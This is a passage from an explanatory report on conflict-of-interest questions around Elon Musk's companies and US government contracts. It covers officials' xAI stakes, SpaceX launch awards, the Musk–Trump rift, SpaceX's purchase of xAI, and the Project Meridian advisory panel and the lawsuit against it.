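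That help has not yet ended the suit. In October 2026 Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case but rejected its claim that it could end the suit on its own authority, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). The Justice Department tried again on October 23 with a formal complaint, described in Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026). A week later the judge denied xAI's own motion to dismiss, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). She has not decided whether xAI broke the Clean Air Act.

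Grok also became part of a government service for the public. On September 29, 2026, Trump launched America.gov, a website with a chatbot that answers questions using information from about 29,000 federal sites. Blanco (2026) reports in *America.gov* that Joe Gebbia, the administration's chief design officer, told CNBC the chatbot uses both Google's Gemini and Grok.

### Officials with a financial interest in xAI

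At least one senior official who dealt with AI companies owned part of xAI. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, oversees the Pentagon's negotiations with AI companies. In March 2025 he disclosed a stake in xAI worth between $500,000 and $1 million. He sold it on January 9, 2026, for between $5 million and $25 million. Because disclosure forms give values only in ranges, his gain could have been anywhere from $4 million to $24.5 million. Headlines reported it as $24 million, near the top of that range.

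The timing of Michael's sale matters more than the amount. He still owned the stake when the Pentagon made the July 2025 award and when it signed the GenAI.mil agreement on December 22, but he had sold it by the time of the February 2026 agreement on classified systems.

If Michael worked personally and substantially on either of the first two agreements without a waiver, he would have a serious problem under the conflict-of-interest statute. His disclosures establish the financial interest, and his job makes it plausible that he took part, particularly in the December agreement. But no public document shows what he did on either one, and IBTimes UK's *Who is Emil Michael?* reported that the Pentagon maintains he followed the rules. Raw Story's *Trump official in legal hot water after murky $24 million stock sale*, drawing on the Guardian's reporting, said it is also unclear who bought the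 shares. Because xAI was a private company, there was no stock-market price to compare with what he received.

The other documented holdings are less closely connected to xAI's contracts. Army Undersecretary Michael Obadal bought between $1,001 and $15,000 of SpaceX stock in June 2026, on the day the company went public and four months after it acquired xAI. An Army spokesperson said he had used an ordinary online brokerage, and SpaceX has no Army contracts, according to Levinthal (2026), in *Army leader is personally investing money in this defense contractor*.

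The podcaster Katie Miller, the wife of Trump's senior aide Stephen Miller, held up to $1 million in xAI stock while she criticized rival chatbots and praised Grok. Free Press Journal's *Podcaster Katie Miller Vilified ChatGPT For Nine Months* recounted the Washington Post's analysis of her posts and her denial that anyone had paid her for them. The conflict-of-interest statute also covers a spouse's investments, so her stake would matter if her husband took part in a decision about xAI, but there is no public evidence that he did.

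## SpaceX's defense contracts, the break with Trump and Musk's return as a Pentagon adviser

No agency is known to have paid xAI while Musk was in office. SpaceX was already one of the government's most important contractors, and the early warnings about Musk's role mostly concerned rockets and satellites.

### SpaceX's government work in 2025

The US government mainly buys launches and satellite communications from SpaceX, which carries NASA astronauts to the International Space Station and puts military and intelligence satellites into orbit. *Elon Musk's Pentagon visit sparks more questions about his access* (Myre, 2025), an NPR report, says that the Pentagon pays the company billions of dollars for launches and that the American and Ukrainian militaries both rely heavily on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network. Reuters put SpaceX's government contracts at about $22 billion in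 mid-2025.

On April 4, 2025, while Musk was still a government official, the Space Force assigned SpaceX 28 national security launches, worth about $5.9 billion over several years. United Launch Alliance got 19 and Blue Origin got seven. Democracy Defenders Fund's *Trump Administration Has Benefited Elon Musk’s Businesses Across 25 Federal Agencies* (2026), a press release from an advocacy group, estimates that Musk's firms won $6.3 billion in contracts during his government service. The launch award probably makes up most of that.

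The launch competition had opened in 2023, and SpaceX was the most experienced bidder. No public evidence shows that Musk intervened. But the award came while the purchasing rule against contracts with businesses owned by government employees still applied to him. It was therefore legal under that rule only if he qualified for the exception for advisers who are not in a position to influence an award.

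Ethics experts warned about conflicts of interest two months before the inauguration, in Defense One's *Musk's government roles create 'clear avenues for serious conflicts of interest'* (2024). In February, Defense One (2025) pointed out that DOGE's arrival at the Pentagon would put a major contractor in an oversight role. Moore (2025), in *Elon Musk’s Pentagon Conflicts*, wrote that DOGE's work there could bolster the defense contracts of Musk's own companies.

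Someone who advises on spending cuts can help his own company without discussing its contracts. He can recommend cutting a program that a rival supplies, or spare the budget that pays for his company's launches. Advising the Pentagon to cancel a named competitor's contract could violate the conflict-of-interest statute, but advising it to shrink its overall budget generally would not, because that is broad policy. Some of the influence that worried the experts was therefore probably legal.

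In an April 8 letter to the Pentagon, House Oversight Democrats (2025) argued that Musk had the authority of a senior officer who needs Senate confirmation, not that of a temporary employee. They also objected that his status let him avoid the public financial disclosures that senior officials must make.

### The disputed China briefing

In March 2025 the New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that the Pentagon would brief Musk on its top-secret plans for a war with China. Trump wrote that China would "not even be mentioned or discussed". Hegseth said the meeting was an informal one about innovation and efficiency. Musk called the report propaganda and said he looked forward to the prosecution of the leakers.

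The denials were inconsistent. Pentagon officials told NPR that the briefing would focus on China but contain only unclassified information. Another official said it would take place in "the tank", the Joint Chiefs' secure meeting room, and that the admiral in charge of U.S. forces in the Pacific was expected to join remotely. On March 21 Musk instead met Hegseth in his office, according to a Pentagon official. Myre could not establish whether the news coverage had changed the plan.

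According to a later CNN report, reposted in part by the political blog Joe.My.God. (2025), Hegseth asked the director of the Pentagon's most secret programs that same month to give Musk access to more than two dozen of them that concerned China. The department's ethics lawyers said this would not be appropriate, and the idea went no further. CNN's sources, several people familiar with the matter, thought the request might have succeeded if Hegseth had followed the usual process.

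If CNN's account is right, ethics lawyers sometimes constrained Musk, even though the White House had publicly described only his own duty to recuse himself. The conflict was serious because secret programs can reveal years ahead what the military will want to buy, which would help SpaceX, and because Tesla's extensive operations in China give Musk a financial interest in relations with that country. Neither report mentions xAI.

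### The June 2025 break

Musk's quarrel with Trump began over the president's tax and spending bill, which Musk attacked days after leaving government. On June 5, Trump posted that the easiest way to save billions of dollars was to end Musk's government subsidies and contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would begin decommissioning Dragon, the spacecraft NASA uses to send astronauts to the space station, but withdrew the threat within hours. At the start of July, Trump suggested that DOGE look into Musk's subsidies, and Musk told him to cut them all.

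The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2025 that, within days of Trump's threat, officials had begun reviewing SpaceX's federal contracts to see which could be canceled. Josh Gruenbaum, the GSA official who would push that August to restore Grok to the schedule, asked the Pentagon for a list of the contracts. The officials concluded that they could not cancel most of them, because the work was critical to the Defense Department and NASA.

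Musk and Trump took months to reconcile. Musk said on June 11 that some of his posts had gone too far, but on July 5 he announced plans for a new political party. On July 24 Trump denied wanting to destroy Musk's companies and said he wanted them to thrive. The two men shook hands in public on September 21 at a memorial service for the activist Charlie Kirk.

Democracy Defenders Fund's *Trump and Musk* (2026) cites Wall Street Journal reporting that Vice President JD Vance and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles worked behind the scenes to repair Musk's relationship with Trump. By May 2026 Musk was flying to China with Trump on Air Force One. The group also says Musk has spent more than $445 million supporting Republicans in the 2026 election cycle.

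### Favor, demand and dependence

One common explanation for xAI's federal deals is that they depended on Musk's standing with Trump. Another is that agencies wanted Grok or needed to keep Musk's companies as suppliers. Musk's break with Trump offers a rough test of these explanations, because his standing collapsed and then recovered while xAI was negotiating.

| Date | xAI's federal business | Musk and Trump |
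|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | GSA staff meet xAI on June 4; its service agreement is marked as approved on June 26 | Trump threatens Musk's contracts on June 5 |
| July 14, 2025 | The Pentagon announces its award | Musk had announced a new party nine days earlier |
| Late August 2025 | GSA is told that the White House wants Grok back on the schedule | Trump has said he wants Musk's companies to thrive |
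| September 25, 2025 | GSA announces the 42-cent offer | They had shaken hands four days earlier |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | xAI signs agreements for GenAI.mil and classified systems | Reconciled |

The Pentagon gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million six weeks into Musk's quarrel with Trump, so Trump's favor is a poor explanation for the events of June and July. On July 23, White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt told reporters she didn't think Trump wanted agencies to contract with xAI, yet the contract remained in place. However, the Pentagon may have chosen xAI in the spring, while Musk was still influential.

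Demand for the product explains more. The Pentagon and GSA were buying AI from several companies at once, and by February 2026 the Pentagon wanted a supplier that would accept the terms Anthropic had refused. But demand does not explain the August email, because an agency that wanted Grok would not have needed the White House to tell it to put Grok back on sale. It also does not explain why xAI, which was reportedly absent from the Pentagon's plans in March 2025, was among the contract winners by July.

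The government's dependence on SpaceX is a good explanation for why the company's contracts survived, since there was no quick replacement for Dragon or for many of the company's launches. Dependence is a weak explanation for xAI's 2025 deals, because no agency is known to have depended on Grok then, at least three competitors could supply similar models, and xAI was still a separate company from SpaceX.

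The dates fit a mixture of causes better than a single cause. Agency staff appear to have kept pursuing deals with several AI companies while Trump and Musk were quarreling, and the White House intervened for xAI at least once as relations between them improved.

### SpaceX's purchase of xAI

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. Before then, an official could in principle have had a conflict of interest over SpaceX's rockets without having one over xAI's chatbots. Now anyone who owns SpaceX stock also has a financial interest in Grok's sales, and Musk's interest in xAI is part of his interest in SpaceX.

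The merger also makes it more plausible that dependence on SpaceX would explain future AI deals. A department that wanted to drop Grok would now be in a dispute with the company that launches its satellites. No public evidence shows that SpaceX has used its launches or Starlink as leverage in AI negotiations, but officials might consider that risk even without a threat. Sen. Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican, said in October 2026 that the government was "putting too many eggs in one company's basket" in space. According to Democracy Defenders Fund, members of both parties have also called for investigations of Musk's role in a recent slowdown of the satellite connections that Ukraine's military uses.

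Contract totals have also become harder to interpret. The Pentagon named SpaceX as the supplier in its May 2026 announcement about AI on classified networks, so totals for new SpaceX contracts can now include AI work as well as launches.

### The Democracy Defenders Fund count

The group reported on October 30 that Musk's companies had gained at least $10 billion in new government contracts and grants in the 17 months since he left office. It searched federal contract databases, regulatory filings, court documents, financial disclosures and hundreds of news articles, and checked them against announcements by the White House, agencies and Musk's companies. This method can catch awards that a single database would miss, but it relies partly on press reports, and the total is the group's own calculation.

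Little of the $10 billion probably came from xAI's business. Two Pentagon awards to SpaceX for Golden Dome, the planned missile defense system, are worth $4.2 billion and $2.3 billion, together nearly two-thirds of the $10 billion minimum. xAI's July 2025 contract, worth up to $200 million, would add at most 2%, and GSA's offer brings in almost nothing. The terms of the classified agreements are not public, so xAI's share could be larger.

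Democracy Defenders Fund says both Golden Dome awards went through an accelerated process that bypassed many standard procedures. It also says the Pentagon's requirements were so closely tailored to SpaceX that some competitors decided not to bid. If so, that would be better evidence of favoritism than the total, because SpaceX would have won a lot of launch work under any president. But the requirements might have been narrow because only SpaceX could do the work soon enough.

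The group's headline finding is that 25 departments and agencies benefited Musk's businesses, but in the text of its press release the group says more cautiously that they took actions "benefiting or potentially benefiting" them. The group also acknowledges there that the end of electric-vehicle tax credits, changes to emissions standards and Trump's tariffs have hurt Tesla.

The report recommends that Congress bar government contractors from serving as special government employees. Rep. Pocan's 2025 bill would have let them serve but canceled their contracts. A ban would be less disruptive, since agencies would keep their suppliers and lose only the adviser. To avoid the gap in Pocan's bill, the ban would need to cover the owners and executives of companies that hold contracts. Under such a ban, SpaceX's contracts alone would have kept Musk out of his DOGE post, but xAI could still have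 won contracts after he left. The ban also might not cover his current Pentagon role, because the department has not said that he is a special government employee.

### Project Meridian

On September 30, 2026, the day after Musk sat beside Trump at a White House lunch with technology executives, Hegseth announced a study called Project Meridian: The Future of Warfare. Musk leads the study with Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons maker Anduril, and Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House. *Musk returns to Trump world for Pentagon war study* (Demarest, 2026) described Musk as advising the administration again.

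The study is to identify the weapons and technologies troops will need in future wars and propose ways to start developing, testing and fielding them. *Project Meridian* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the study covers every domain of warfare, from underground to the space between Earth and the Moon. Hegseth said it was not about new strategies or policies. The findings are due in a public report with a classified annex by January 28, 2027, 120 days after the announcement.

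In his memo, Hegseth listed technologies that he expects to transform warfare, including AI, robotics, autonomous systems, biotechnology and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future* (Turse, 2026) reports that the memo is only four paragraphs long and quotes former defense officials and contracting experts worried about waste and conflicts of interest. McQue and Bowman (2026) reported for NPR, in *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries*, that SpaceX and Anduril could benefit from the study's recommendations on autonomous weapons. xAI could benefit too, because its models already run on the military's classified networks. But Meridian came after all of xAI's known Pentagon agreements, so it can only affect later ones.

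Emil Michael, the Pentagon technology chief who owned xAI stock until January 2026, oversees the project. The nonprofit MITRE, which runs research centers for the government, announced on October 2 that it would lead the work. A Pentagon spokesperson told NPR that MITRE is responsible for the analysis and recommendations and has safeguards against conflicts of interest, according to The Dispute Index's *Project Meridian lawsuit* (2026). The department also said a MITRE-run center would write the final report. xAI and Anduril did not answer NPR's questions about conflicts.

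MITRE's role could be a real protection if its staff can reject what Musk and Luckey propose. But the Pentagon did not explain in its reply what the safeguards require or whether either man must stay out of discussions that affect his company.

The department also did not say whether Musk is a special government employee or a contractor. The conflict-of-interest statute would again apply to him if he is a special government employee, but generally not if he is a contractor or an unpaid adviser to MITRE. In that case, the main limits would be MITRE's own rules and the terms of its contract.

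His status would also affect which waiver he could get. The looser waiver for special government employees is available only to members of committees covered by the Federal Advisory Committee Act. If the Pentagon maintains that Meridian is not such a committee, it cannot consistently use that waiver for Musk.

### The advisory committee lawsuit

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972 to stop private interests from shaping policy through informal panels. When an agency sets up or controls a group that includes outsiders to get advice, the law requires a charter, public notice of meetings, open meetings and records, and a fairly balanced membership. Agencies can close sessions that deal with classified information, but the group still needs a charter and a fairly balanced membership. The law would still apply if Musk and the others were made special government employees,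 because its exemption for panels of government employees covers only full-time and permanent part-time staff.

On November 2, 2026, the watchdog groups Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), Public Citizen and the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) sued the Defense Department, Hegseth and Michael in federal court in Washington (No. 26-cv-3856). Their *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Meridian had already held at least two meetings without complying with the law's requirements. It also objects that Musk, Luckey and other members have financial stakes in the findings, and that nobody on the panel represents concerns about the public risks and costs of relying on AI in war. POGO's *New Lawsuit Challenges Hegseth’s Illegal ‘Future of Warfare’ Committee* (2026) reports that more than a dozen other members have substantial financial interests.

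The case may depend on who really created and runs the panel. In *Food Chemical News v. Young* (1990), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the act did not cover an expert panel that a private scientific organization had set up and managed under contract with the Food and Drug Administration. The Pentagon could argue that MITRE's role is similar. Hegseth's memo gives that argument some support, because it says Michael will commission the project through a partner organization.

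The groups have a good answer, because Hegseth commissioned the study and set its deadline, and the department announced its three leaders two days before MITRE announced its own role. The Dispute Index dates the panel's first meeting to September 30, the day of Hegseth's speech. Federal News Network's *Pentagon sued over its Project Meridian advisory committee* (2026) quotes POGO's Scott Amey, who said the department was presenting the panel as "some kind of contractor-like service" although the memo describes its work differently. From the public facts, the Pentagon seems to have had much more control over Meridian than the Food and Drug Administration had over the 1990 panel, but the contract with MITRE could change that assessment.

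On November 16 the groups asked the court to cancel Hegseth's memo, halt the panel until it complies with the act, and stop the Pentagon from relying on the panel's recommendations. They also asked for an order to preserve the panel's records, according to POGO's *Watchdogs Seek Ruling to Halt Pentagon Panel Stacked with Defense Industry Insiders* (2026). The court had not ruled when POGO announced the motion the next day, ten weeks before the report was due.

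Musk could keep his role even if the groups won. The act requires a balanced committee but does not exclude people with financial interests, so the Pentagon could write a charter, open the records, add members with other views and keep him as a leader.
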